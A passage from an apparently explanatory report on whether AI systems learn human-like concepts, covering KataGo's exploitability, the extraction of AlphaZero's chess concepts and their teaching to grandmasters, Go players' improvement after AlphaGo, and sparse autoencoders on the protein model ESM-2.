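Another defence of natural abstractions is that the attack itself is evidence for them. The adversary beat KataGo with a plan that people can describe in terms of live groups and races to capture, rather than with a series of slightly odd moves that added up to nothing a person could name. Pelrine learned the plan from the adversary's games. This is some evidence that the adversary, KataGo and human players divide up the board in similar ways, but it is not very strong, because the rules of Go define capture and liberties,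 and any program that plays to win must deal with both.

This case also doesn't clearly fit Yudkowsky's expectation that concepts match better on plain facts than on threats and plans. If Wu is right, KataGo gets a plain fact wrong, namely the number of empty points next to some stones. If it instead misjudges whether the ring can survive, which depends on both players' future moves, the failure is roughly the kind Yudkowsky would expect.

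## 2023–2025: Extracting chess concepts that humans lack

McGrath and colleagues trained probes on AlphaZero that could find only concepts people had already listed. Schut and colleagues instead started from AlphaZero's decisions. Where it chose one line of play over another, they looked for a direction in its activations that separated the two lines, and only then asked whether people had the concept. They released the work in October 2023, and a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in *PNAS* in March 2025.

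### Choosing the positions

To find positions where an advanced concept was likely to matter, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves.

If the stronger version of AlphaZero has a concept that the weaker one lacks, AlphaZero learned it late in training. The researchers acknowledge that grandmasters may still know that concept. The two versions may also have all the same concepts and differ only in how they weight them.

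### Turning a preference into a vector

For each position, the researchers compared the line that AlphaZero's search favoured with a rejected line that had a lower value or fewer visits. AlphaZero might favour a line because it increases something, such as piece activity, or because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. When the two lines had similar values and visit counts, the choice between them was probably arbitrary, so the researchers ignored the pair.

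They then looked for a vector **v** that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v**·**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**ₜ⁻ for every t up to T.

Here **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the network's activations after t moves along the chosen and the rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. Minimising ‖**v**‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the components of **v**, pushes most of them to zero, as it did in the probes. If the concept is something AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. If the concept matters only to the player whose plan it is, the inequality applies only to every second position.

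A network with two activations can show how this works. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as printed, so the example requires the chosen line to score at least 1 more than the rejected line.

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

If **v** is (a, b), the two conditions are 2a − b ≥ 1 and 3a + b ≥ 1. The vectors (0.4, −0.2) and (0.5, 0) both meet them, and the absolute values of their components add up to 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. No vector that meets the conditions has a sum below 0.5, because 2a − b is at most twice that sum. The method therefore returns (0.5, 0), which does not use the second activation. Minimising ordinary length would have given (0.4, −0.2), which uses both.

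Suppose the search also rejected another line, which follows the chosen one for a move and then branches off to a position with activations (4, 0). The first activation is the same as in the chosen line, so it cannot explain this choice. The difference is (0, 2), which adds the condition 2b ≥ 1, and the smallest vector that meets all the conditions becomes (0.75, 0.5). Schut and her co-workers added such lines at several depths to reduce noise and make it less likely that one vector would mix several concepts.

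Even so, many vectors will satisfy these conditions. A line of ten positions with five rejected alternatives gives at most 50 inequalities, while **v** has 16,384 components in AlphaZero's main layers. Some of the vectors that fit will reflect an accident of one position. The researchers accept that many of their candidates do this or represent concepts people already have.

### Checks on known concepts

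Before using the method to look for unknown concepts, Schut and colleagues tested it on known ones. For concepts visible in a single position, they used labelled positions and required **v**·**z** ≥ 0 wherever the concept was present. They report that the method found good vectors from relatively few examples. This shows that the optimisation can recover a concept when the examples share one, but a vector found without labels may still not represent a single idea.

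The 2023 version also includes an amplification test, which adds more of a concept vector to the network's activations to see how its play changes. This is a stricter test than a probe score. If the network's choice of move changes in the expected way, the vector has some influence on play. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a short LessWrong post, mentions related work by Alex Turner's research group, which steered the language model GPT-2 and some game-playing agents by adding and subtracting vectors.

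Amplification may produce a state that the network would never reach in play, a weakness that McGrath and colleagues saw in any direct edit to a chess network. The main text of the journal version omits the amplification test and relies on teaching instead.

### Can another network learn it?

Schut and colleagues count only useful knowledge as a concept, so they required each candidate concept to help a learner. For each candidate, they searched for other positions, called prototypes, in which its vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step. They then split the prototypes randomly into training and test sets.

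The learner was an earlier version of AlphaZero, which understood chess but apparently lacked the concept. The researchers used the latest version that agreed with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. If there were 20 test positions, for example, the student could match its teacher in no more than three. They then adjusted the student to reduce

Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x)),

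summed over the training prototypes x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when teacher and student give every move the same probability, and grows as they disagree. Finally, the researchers counted how often the student chose the teacher's move on the test prototypes.

Because a stronger player's moves might help the student whatever the positions were, the researchers taught a second copy of the student with random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they plot, the student that studied prototypes learned the concept faster. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved its play on the concept as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have.

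That student also improved more on random positions than the student trained on random positions, which is odd if each set of prototypes teaches one specific concept. The prototypes may be better training material in general, perhaps because they have clearer plans and fewer routine moves. The comparison shows that the vectors can be used to find instructive positions, but it is weaker evidence that each vector represents a distinct idea.

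This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues report that figure together with the 20% rule for choosing a student, so some candidates may have been removed because no version of AlphaZero was weak enough on the concept to qualify as the student, rather than because a student failed to learn it. Passing the filter also doesn't show that a person could learn the concept, because teacher and student are versions of the same network and the student may already have most of what it needs to learn it.

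### Is it in human games?

The second filter compares each vector with two sets of positions, one from AlphaZero's games and one from grandmasters' games. The researchers ran both through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a table of numbers, to get a list of directions for each set. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from the first k directions on each list:

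novelty = min_β ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**u**ᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**u**ᵢᵃ‖².

The directions **u**ᵢʰ come from human games and **u**ᵢᵃ from AlphaZero's, and the weights β and γ minimize the error in rebuilding **v** from each set. The first term is the error with the human directions, and the second is the error with AlphaZero's. A positive score means that **v** can be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

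The vector (0.5, 0) can serve as an example again, with k = 1 and a main direction of (0.6, 0.8) in human games and (0.8, 0.6) in AlphaZero's games. The nearest multiple of the human direction is (0.18, 0.24), which leaves a squared error of 0.16. The nearest multiple of AlphaZero's direction is (0.32, 0.24), which leaves 0.09. The novelty score is the difference, 0.07. With k = 2 the score would fall to zero, because any two different directions can rebuild every vector in a plane. This doesn't happen in AlphaZero's layer 19, where human games cover fewer than half of the dimensions.

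The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error at every value of k they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one. So about 24 of every 1,000 candidates were teachable, and about 17 passed both filters.

Nearly three-quarters of the teachable concepts therefore counted as novel, but that share may reflect the filter more than the concepts. A concept can pass with a tiny advantage as long as the advantage appears at every k. The researchers also found the vectors in positions from AlphaZero's games, which may favor AlphaZero's directions from the start. A useful control would be to fit vectors for familiar concepts, such as king safety, to the same positions and see how many the filter rejects.

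### The evidence from rank

The researchers' use of the novelty filter assumes that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. They support this assumption by comparing ranks. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions among them. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) have rank 2 because the third is the sum of the other two.

Schut and colleagues used 17,184 positions of each kind, more than the number of activations in any layer they examined, so that the number of positions would not limit the rank. They treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts.

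| | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19, the last in the main part of the network | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23, which helps to choose the move | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games have 412 more independent directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. At layer 23, they have 227 more. The researchers therefore searched for new concepts in these two layers.

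In the journal version, Schut and colleagues conclude that the difference in the later layers has some cause other than AlphaZero reaching more varied positions than people do. More varied positions should also give the network's input a higher rank, but the input's rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games than for human games.

The argument fails because a new combination of familiar inputs can raise the rank in a later layer without raising it at the input. For example, a network might have one input that is 1 when a knight is on a certain square, and another that is 1 when a queen is on a different square. Its next layer copies both inputs and adds a third activation that is 1 only when both pieces are in place. If one collection of positions contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another contains those and (1, 1), both have rank 2 at the input. In the next layer, the first collection gives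 (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which still have rank 2, while the second adds (1, 1, 1) and has rank 3.

The second collection has the same input rank as the first but is more varied, and a human player who understands knights and queens could understand everything in it. Chess has a huge number of such combinations. AlphaZero's games could easily contain some that grandmasters' games don't, just because it plays differently.

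More fundamentally, these figures don't count human concepts, because the human column describes how AlphaZero's network responds to grandmasters' positions, rather than how grandmasters see them. The ranks would even allow human games to contain thousands of directions that are absent from AlphaZero's games, since 7,857 and 8,269 add up to less than 16,384. Those directions would not be concepts that AlphaZero lacks, because they are in its own network. By the same reasoning, a direction that appears only in AlphaZero's games need not be a concept that people lack.

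The comparison can also miss concepts that only the machine has. A grandmaster game may reach a position where AlphaZero's network detects an opportunity that neither player noticed. The direction that represents this opportunity then counts towards the human total, even if no human has the concept.

Ranks from a second sample of grandmaster games would show how much ranks vary by chance. Games played by Stockfish 8 would be a good test of the explanation, because people wrote the concepts it uses to judge positions. If its games also had more directions than human games, unfamiliar positions would be the more likely cause.

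The rank comparison is thus decent evidence that AlphaZero's network does something more often in its own games than in human ones, but it doesn't show whether people lack the concepts involved. That requires evidence from people, and Schut and colleagues then tested whether four grandmasters could learn from the prototypes.

### What the surviving concepts look like

In one of the prototypes, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. The plan takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues say it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any such label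 oversimplifies it.

In a prototype of another concept, the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3, but AlphaZero first plays it to g5. This provokes Black to attack the bishop with a pawn on h6, and only then does the bishop retreat to e3. Later in the line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six. White stands better after the sacrifice because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and the sacrifice would lose had the pawn not moved there.

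Strong players know every idea in these plans, such as provoking a weakness or sometimes giving up a queen. They are surprised by where AlphaZero applies these ideas and how it combines them. The researchers similarly suggest that people have fixed expectations about which concepts apply in a position and how much they matter, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

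This sounds more like different weighting than a machine-only concept. Schut and colleagues can still call it machine-unique knowledge (M−H), because they include new connections between existing concepts in that category. But this is a weaker claim than saying that AlphaZero divides up the game in ways that people do not.

The researchers could fairly reply that any description in ordinary language will make a concept resemble existing ones, because words refer to ideas that people already have. A truly new concept might need a new word. If so, the concept described as "manoeuvres that span the whole board" could be unfamiliar even though the description sounds familiar. But one could defend any candidate concept this way, including a vector that stands for no single idea. The researchers concede that it isn't clear what the prototypes of the h6 concept have in common.

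To interpret the new vector, they built a graph that links it to vectors for human concepts, based on how strongly the concepts are related and how often they occur together. The new concept tends to come before an increase in White's space, and is more likely when White has little space. It is also linked to recapturing pieces, perhaps because White plans to win material back later. These links indicate when the concept appears, but they are far from a definition that would let someone decide whether a new position contains it.

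This matters for ontology identification, where the task is reversed. The LessWrong post mentions Collin Burns's argument that methods that need no human labels should still work on superhuman systems, and could be a practical way to elicit latent knowledge. But the vault's owners in that problem already know which concept they want, the diamond's location, and need to find it in the AI, whereas Schut and colleagues find directions in the AI and then have to work out what they mean.

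### The selection effect

The method is most likely to find concepts that people could grasp. It searches only for linear directions in the activations and favors those that involve few activations. It looks for one concept behind each plan, although a plan may depend on several. The concept must also recur in enough positions to supply prototypes, and a weaker network must be able to learn it from a few examples. The method would probably miss a concept that AlphaZero spreads over thousands of activations, or one that makes sense only alongside ten others.

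Each condition has a practical justification, and the researchers acknowledge that they found only a subset of AlphaZero's concepts. They wanted concepts they could teach, so it made sense to discard the ones they couldn't. But this filtering makes the remaining concepts a poor sample for judging how alien AlphaZero's concepts are in general.

Olah, for example, guessed that a superhuman Go program would have concepts that players lack but could learn with effort. If grandmasters can learn the extracted concepts, that shows such concepts exist in chess, but not that they are typical, because the method discards anything that is too hard to teach. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure how many real concepts the student couldn't learn, because the discarded vectors probably include noise, one-off patterns and things that early versions of AlphaZero already knew.

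It is also not known how far the surviving concepts extend. Lomasov and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only standard chess. Nobody has tested whether the same vectors pick out the same plans when the pieces start on different squares, as in Chess960.

### Later methods

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied the idea of comparing chosen and rejected lines to Leela Chess Zero. Instead of solving a separate problem for each concept, he trained one model to break activations down into a large dictionary of features. He divided the dictionary into common features **c**, which should respond equally to both lines, and differentiating features **d**, which should respond to only one. To push the features into these roles, the training penalises

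‖**c**⁺ − **c**⁻‖₁ + ‖**d**⁺ ⊙ **d**⁻‖₁,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first part is zero when the common features match. The second is zero when no differentiating feature is active in both lines.

The features were poor predictors of which line Leela chose. A linear probe that used all of them to tell chosen lines from rejected ones had an F1 score of 0.578, where a perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing on an even mixture scores about 0.5. This is compatible with the results of Schut and colleagues, who fitted a separate vector to each choice, because different choices may depend on different factors. The features Poupart chose as examples also seem familiar. One responds to a king and the safe squares near it, and another to threats by a rook.

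Other researchers have turned from activations to language. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models explain why one chess move is better than another, and scored each explanation by how well the motif it describes carries over to new positions. When asked directly, the models did badly, often pointing out surface features of the board. Press and Golubev then introduced BinProp, which looks for properties that appear in one move's continuation but not in the other's. It needs no extra training and nearly tripled the average score. It also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without any adjustment.

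Scoring a motif on new positions resembles the teachability filter, since both discard ideas that apply to only one position. BinProp also avoids the problem of unlabelled vectors, because its concepts are sentences that a player can read and check. But this makes the selection effect stronger, since a concept has to be expressible in words that a language model already knows. BinProp is therefore better suited to finding ideas that players have overlooked than ideas they have no words for.

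## 2023–2025: Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn. To find out whether people could learn them too, they tested four of the world's strongest chess players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held a world title. Gukesh became world champion in 2024, after the tests, while Hou is a former women's champion and Vachier-Lagrave a former champion at blitz, the fast form of the game. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's games closely for McGrath and colleagues, so at least one of the four knew its style well.

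### Three rounds of puzzles

Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first round, the player received four positions per concept and chose a move in each. In the second, the player studied the same positions alongside the lines AlphaZero preferred. In the third, the player received new positions for the same concepts. The researchers also asked for a short written account of the player's thinking.

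Chess trainers often teach with sets of puzzles on a theme, but they can usually name the theme. Here the researchers had only a vector and some examples, and they never told the players which puzzles belonged together. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

The 2023 version of the study gives the scores as percentages. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, also gives the counts, without saying which player had which score:

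| Grandmaster | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In the 2023 version, the fourth player's last score is 44%, or 7 of 16. One puzzle more or less makes little difference to the total.

### Could the improvement be luck?

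The following tests were calculated for this report and are not in the study. Suppose the second round taught the players nothing, and they would have solved the same 37 of the 103 puzzles whichever round each puzzle came in. By Fisher's exact test, a random division of the puzzles would then produce scores at least as lopsided as 13 and 24 about 2.4% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

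The researchers divided the puzzles between the two rounds at random, so the test allows for the chance that the easier ones fell in the last round. But it doesn't account for the puzzles being grouped by player and by concept. Comparing each player only with their own earlier score gives nearly the same result. Generalising to other concepts or players is harder.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time. All four players improved, but they would all move in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The study is therefore decent evidence that these players did better on the later puzzles, but weak evidence that grandmasters in general would.

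The journal version makes the result look firmer by reporting an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calling it statistically significant. A standard error estimates how much an average would vary if researchers repeated the study, and 0.12 is too small for the published counts. Eight rises, two falls and 11 extra correct answers in total imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three times its standard error, rather than seven times. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

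### What else could have raised the scores

Even if the improvement wasn't luck, it might not have come from learning the concepts. When Schut and colleagues taught AI students, they gave a second student random positions for comparison. But for the grandmasters, the journal version reports no control group that studied other material or simply solved two sets of puzzles in a row.

The most plausible alternative is that the players learned to distrust the obvious move. It was often wrong, because the researchers had chosen positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. Suppose that in half the puzzles a player narrows the choice to the obvious move and an odd-looking one that AlphaZero prefers, and in the other half misses AlphaZero's move. Choosing between the two at random would give a score of 25%, and always choosing the odd one would give 50%. Learning to distrust obvious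 moves could therefore produce nearly the whole increase from 25% to 47%, without the player learning any of the concepts.

Schut and colleagues accept that the second round may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. They reply that players at this level already look for such moves routinely, and so are harder to prime than weaker players. This is reasonable, but the players missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves in the first round, so priming could still have helped them find many more.

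Including puzzles from unstudied concepts in the last round would help separate the two explanations. If scores rose equally on studied and unstudied concepts, the players would have learned something general about AlphaZero's puzzles, whereas a rise only on the studied ones would mean they had improved by learning those concepts. The researchers withheld the grandmasters' individual answers for privacy, but they published the puzzles, so others could run this test with other strong players.

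The scoring is also crude. A player gets no credit for a different move that is almost as strong, but full credit for AlphaZero's move even if they chose it for the wrong reason. Measuring how much each chosen move reduced the player's chance of winning would be more informative.

### A concept that one player learned

One grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept behind 9.Bg5 and two of the four later ones. The move 9.Bg5 provokes Black to play h6 before the bishop retreats to e3. The grandmaster played 9.Be3 at once. Both lines lead to the same position with Black to move, except that 9.Bg5 leaves Black's pawn on h6 instead of h7.

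Whether the later queen sacrifice works depends on that pawn. Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's remaining knight then moves to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the attack and takes the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures from e3.

The Lichess post gives a second, more ordinary reason for provoking the pawn move. After 9.Be3, Black can get a good position by exchanging knights on f3, moving the other knight to h5 and pushing a pawn to f5. That push is less effective with a pawn on h6. A player could therefore find 9.Bg5 without seeing the queen sacrifice and would get the same score as a player who saw it.

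In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. Five moves later in its main line, White pushes the pawn in front of its own king to b4, where Black's queen captures it with check. White later gives up a knight as well. In return, White gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. Ordinary chess teaching puts more weight on material and on keeping pawns in front of the king than AlphaZero does here.

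The grandmaster missed this idea too. But after studying the solution, the player explained in familiar terms that the queen stops a knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and is better placed if White later plays b4. The player called that pawn push "not natural". In other comments, the grandmasters also found the ideas clever and sometimes new, but complicated and hard to spot.

On its own, the rise from zero to two correct answers is weak evidence. If the player could always have solved exactly two of the eight puzzles, a random division would put both in the last round 21% of the time. Every result for a single concept has this problem, because each is based on at most eight answers.

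### A concept that was not learned

The 2023 version also discusses a concept that a grandmaster failed to learn, using the moves 33.g4 and 18.a4 from two puzzles. Both are pawn advances by White, one on the kingside and the other on the queenside. Pawn advances are so common that a player can't identify a shared idea from these two moves alone and has to work it out from the sequences of moves that follow, with only four examples to compare.

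Such a failure could mean that the concept is too alien for people to grasp, but it could also mean that four examples were too few, that the later puzzles happened to be harder, or that the vector doesn't represent a single idea. Schut and colleagues also mention that overthinking may have affected the scores. Priming could lower a score as well as raise it, because a player who has just seen a series of surprising solutions might overlook a straightforward one.

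The five concepts on which scores fell or stayed level therefore haven't been shown to be beyond human reach. Stronger evidence would be a concept that players still couldn't use after weeks of study and many more examples. The grandmasters had a fixed time limit, and the researchers suggest letting players in future studies test their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies.

### Finding the move and sharing the concept

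People who learn to find AlphaZero's moves may not have learned its concepts. The Lichess post argues that the grandmasters may have known the relevant concepts from the start. Strong players often notice an idea but reject it because they overlook a critical move in the variations or misjudge how the idea compares with others. AlphaZero calculates better, so it finds the right move more often. In the bishop puzzle, provoking the pawn is a standard idea, and the hard part is seeing that a queen sacrifice works four moves later.

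This explains the low scores in the first round better than the improvement. Looking at 12 or 16 solutions is unlikely to make a grandmaster a better calculator. If the improvement is real, the players probably changed which moves they considered or how highly they valued the resulting positions.

This fits Schut's suggestion that people and AlphaZero differ over which concepts matter in a position and how much. In the queen sacrifice, a grandmaster and AlphaZero can both recognize what White gives up and that Black's king is weak, but they differ on whether the weak king is worth the lost material.

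The researchers also give a reason for divergence that doesn't involve concepts. AlphaZero learned to play the best move, whereas people play to beat particular opponents, who get tired, run short of time or dislike certain positions. A grandmaster may prefer a slightly worse move that is difficult to answer. That choice would count as an error in this study, even if the grandmaster understood the position perfectly.

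Grandmasters could not have learned much from four examples if the concepts were built from unfamiliar parts. If their improvement was real, the concepts are therefore more likely to be new combinations or weightings of things they already knew. This agrees with Olah's guess that people could learn a superhuman program's abstractions with effort, but it offers little support for his expectation that those abstractions would be increasingly alien.

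Researchers would have to check which positions a player thinks a concept applies to in order to test whether the player shares it with AlphaZero. They could show the player pairs of positions that differ by one pawn, such as the positions with h6 and h7, and ask in which one the plan works. They could also ask the player to sort unlabelled puzzles from several concepts into groups. If these groups matched those of the vectors, the player and AlphaZero would be classifying positions in the same way. The study's scores can't show this, because a player can solve a puzzle without knowing which other puzzles belong with it.

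### Go players after AlphaGo

Four grandmasters solving about a hundred puzzles can't show how far human players have adopted machine ideas. There is much more evidence in Go, where there are records of professional games from long before AlphaGo and from after it. Lee Sedol said his match against AlphaGo made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found that people learned from AI mainly in that part. For each move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after both. The quality score is

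100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move).

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scores 97%. A move that differs from KataGo's but is nearly as good therefore still scores close to 100%, unlike in the grandmaster study, where scoring was all-or-nothing.

After adjusting for differences between players, the researchers found that quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. They also recorded the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. These new moves had tended to come later as the database grew, but after 2016 they began to come earlier.

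New moves also improved. Before superhuman programs arrived, a new move scored on average 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because new moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

The simplest explanation is that professionals memorised what the programs played. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

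- About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed those, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement.
- Almost every game is in a new position by move 21, where memorised sequences no longer help. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
- Players chose better replies even just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dated just before the programs' arrival, so that copied moves would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

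These checks make it likely that professionals learned something they could apply in unfamiliar positions, though not necessarily a new concept. A player who gives more weight to influence, as in the example of move 37, will choose different moves throughout the game while using the same concepts as before.

Using KataGo to measure move quality also introduces bias. If professionals learn to play the moves it rates highly, their scores will rise even where those moves bring no practical advantage. KataGo's trouble with rings should matter little here, since the danger usually develops after the first 60 moves. Measuring quality with a very different program would be a useful check.

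A natural experiment supports the view that AI caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. *Computers and chess masters*, a paper on elite chess, describes a study of Go players in the Korean army who had no access to an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. They showed no significant improvement, while their peers with access did improve. The soldiers come closer to the comparison group that the grandmaster study lacked, although they may also have had less time to practise.

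Sukwoong Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from nearly 750,000 professional moves, according to the University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Choi's group found move quality improved by about two percentage points in under two years, then levelled off. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a comparison of moves from the last 300 years of human games with those chosen by an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero. The moves matched more and more often over time, and the rise was steep after 2017, when players could use such a program. The slower rise before then is more interesting for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because nobody could have been copying a superhuman program. Human players and self-play seem to have been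 converging independently on some of the same moves, though possibly for different reasons.

### AlphaZero's ideas in human chess

Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta looked for a comparable effect in chess. In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they ask whether AI can improve human understanding by producing "tabula rasa" ideas, which come from a system that started without human knowledge. They treat AlphaZero's introduction as an exogenous shock, meaning that its timing did not depend on how human chess was developing. If human play then changed in a way that earlier trends don't predict, AlphaZero is a plausible cause. They claim to provide the first causal evidence that an AI of this kind affects how people produce ideas.

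Changes in human play are harder to attribute to one program in chess. Players had trained with superhuman engines for many years before AlphaZero, so they did not switch suddenly from human teachers to machines. DeepMind has kept AlphaZero's code private, and players learned about its style from published games and from *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's book analysing them. Leela Chess Zero, which anyone could use, appeared soon after AlphaZero. A later change in human play could therefore come from AlphaZero's ideas, from training with Leela, or from both.

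The measured gap between a program's concepts and people's also changes as people adopt the program's ideas. Schut's novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Once grandmasters start to use an idea, it appears in their games too, so a concept vector that once passed the filter may no longer do so, even though AlphaZero hasn't changed.

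## 2022–2026: Concepts in models trained on scientific data

When a protein model's prediction conflicts with a biologist's view, only an experiment can show which is right, and often nobody has run it. Biologists have no complete set of rules to consult, as players of chess and Go do. A grandmaster who doubts one of AlphaZero's ideas can play it out on a board, where the rules determine who wins. Anyone can prove that KataGo is wrong about a cyclic group, because the rules of Go define a liberty.

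Human concepts may themselves be wrong. The computational biologist Matthew Carter argues in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) that a powerful enough scientific AI could change the concepts people use to describe the world, whereas a stronger chess engine can't change how the pieces move. Scientists have replaced their own concepts several times. Biologists once thought of species as fixed creations, and a model from that era that lacked this concept would have been ahead of them. Carter worries that future discoveries may go unused because they come in concepts nobody can connect with their own, though his examples of such a science come mostly from fiction.

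Human choices also shape the training data. AlphaZero produced its own games, whereas scientific models learn from whatever people chose to sequence, simulate or sample. For example, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) note in *LAMBDA* that databases of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, are biased towards those that attack common human pathogens. A model can therefore reflect human interests even when it is trained without human labels.

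It is harder to say which of these models are superhuman. People can't do most of the tasks unaided, so researchers compare the models with other programs and laboratory tests, and the models sometimes do worse.

### Sparse autoencoders

A network with 320 activations may have to represent thousands of concepts, so it uses each activation for several of them. Researchers call this superposition. It makes individual activations hard to interpret.

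A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts. It rewrites the first network's activations **x** as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ.

Each direction **d**ᵢ is a feature, fᵢ(**x**) measures how active that feature is on the input, and **b** is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce **x** accurately with only a few active features. A common way to limit the number of active features is to penalize the sum of the fᵢ.

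Suppose a network has two activations, the constant is zero, and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reproduce the activations (3, 4) as three times the first direction plus four times the second, with coefficients that add up to 7. It can also reproduce them as five times the third direction, and the penalty is smaller because the only coefficient is 5. If the third direction stands for a place where a protein binds zinc, neither activation alone reveals it, because each is also high for other reasons.

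To use a linear probe, researchers choose a human concept and look for it in the network. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require them to choose a concept first, so it can reveal features nobody thought to look for, but researchers then have to work out what those features mean. They also choose the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, so the number of features is not the number of concepts the network has.

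### Known biology in a protein model

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in hidden amino acids in natural protein sequences. They used the eight-million-parameter version and expanded the 320 activations in each of its six layers into 10,240 features.

To find out what the features meant, they compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. These include binding sites, structural patterns and larger functional regions called domains. The score for each pairing of a feature with a concept was

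F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the amino acids a feature marks that have the annotation. Recall is the share of annotated regions in which the feature marks at least one amino acid. Simon and Zou counted recall by region rather than by amino acid because features were often much more specific than annotations. One feature marked two amino acids in a domain hundreds of amino acids long. It marked them in all 45 examples and nowhere else, but counting by amino acid would have given it a recall of only 0.011.

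A match required an F1 score above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

| What they compared with Swiss-Prot | Most matches in any layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2's original activations | 46 | 15 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Features from ESM-2 with its weights shuffled | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled model still produced hundreds of features that tracked a single type of amino acid, so these features can come from the data alone. The more complex biological features depend on what ESM-2 learned.

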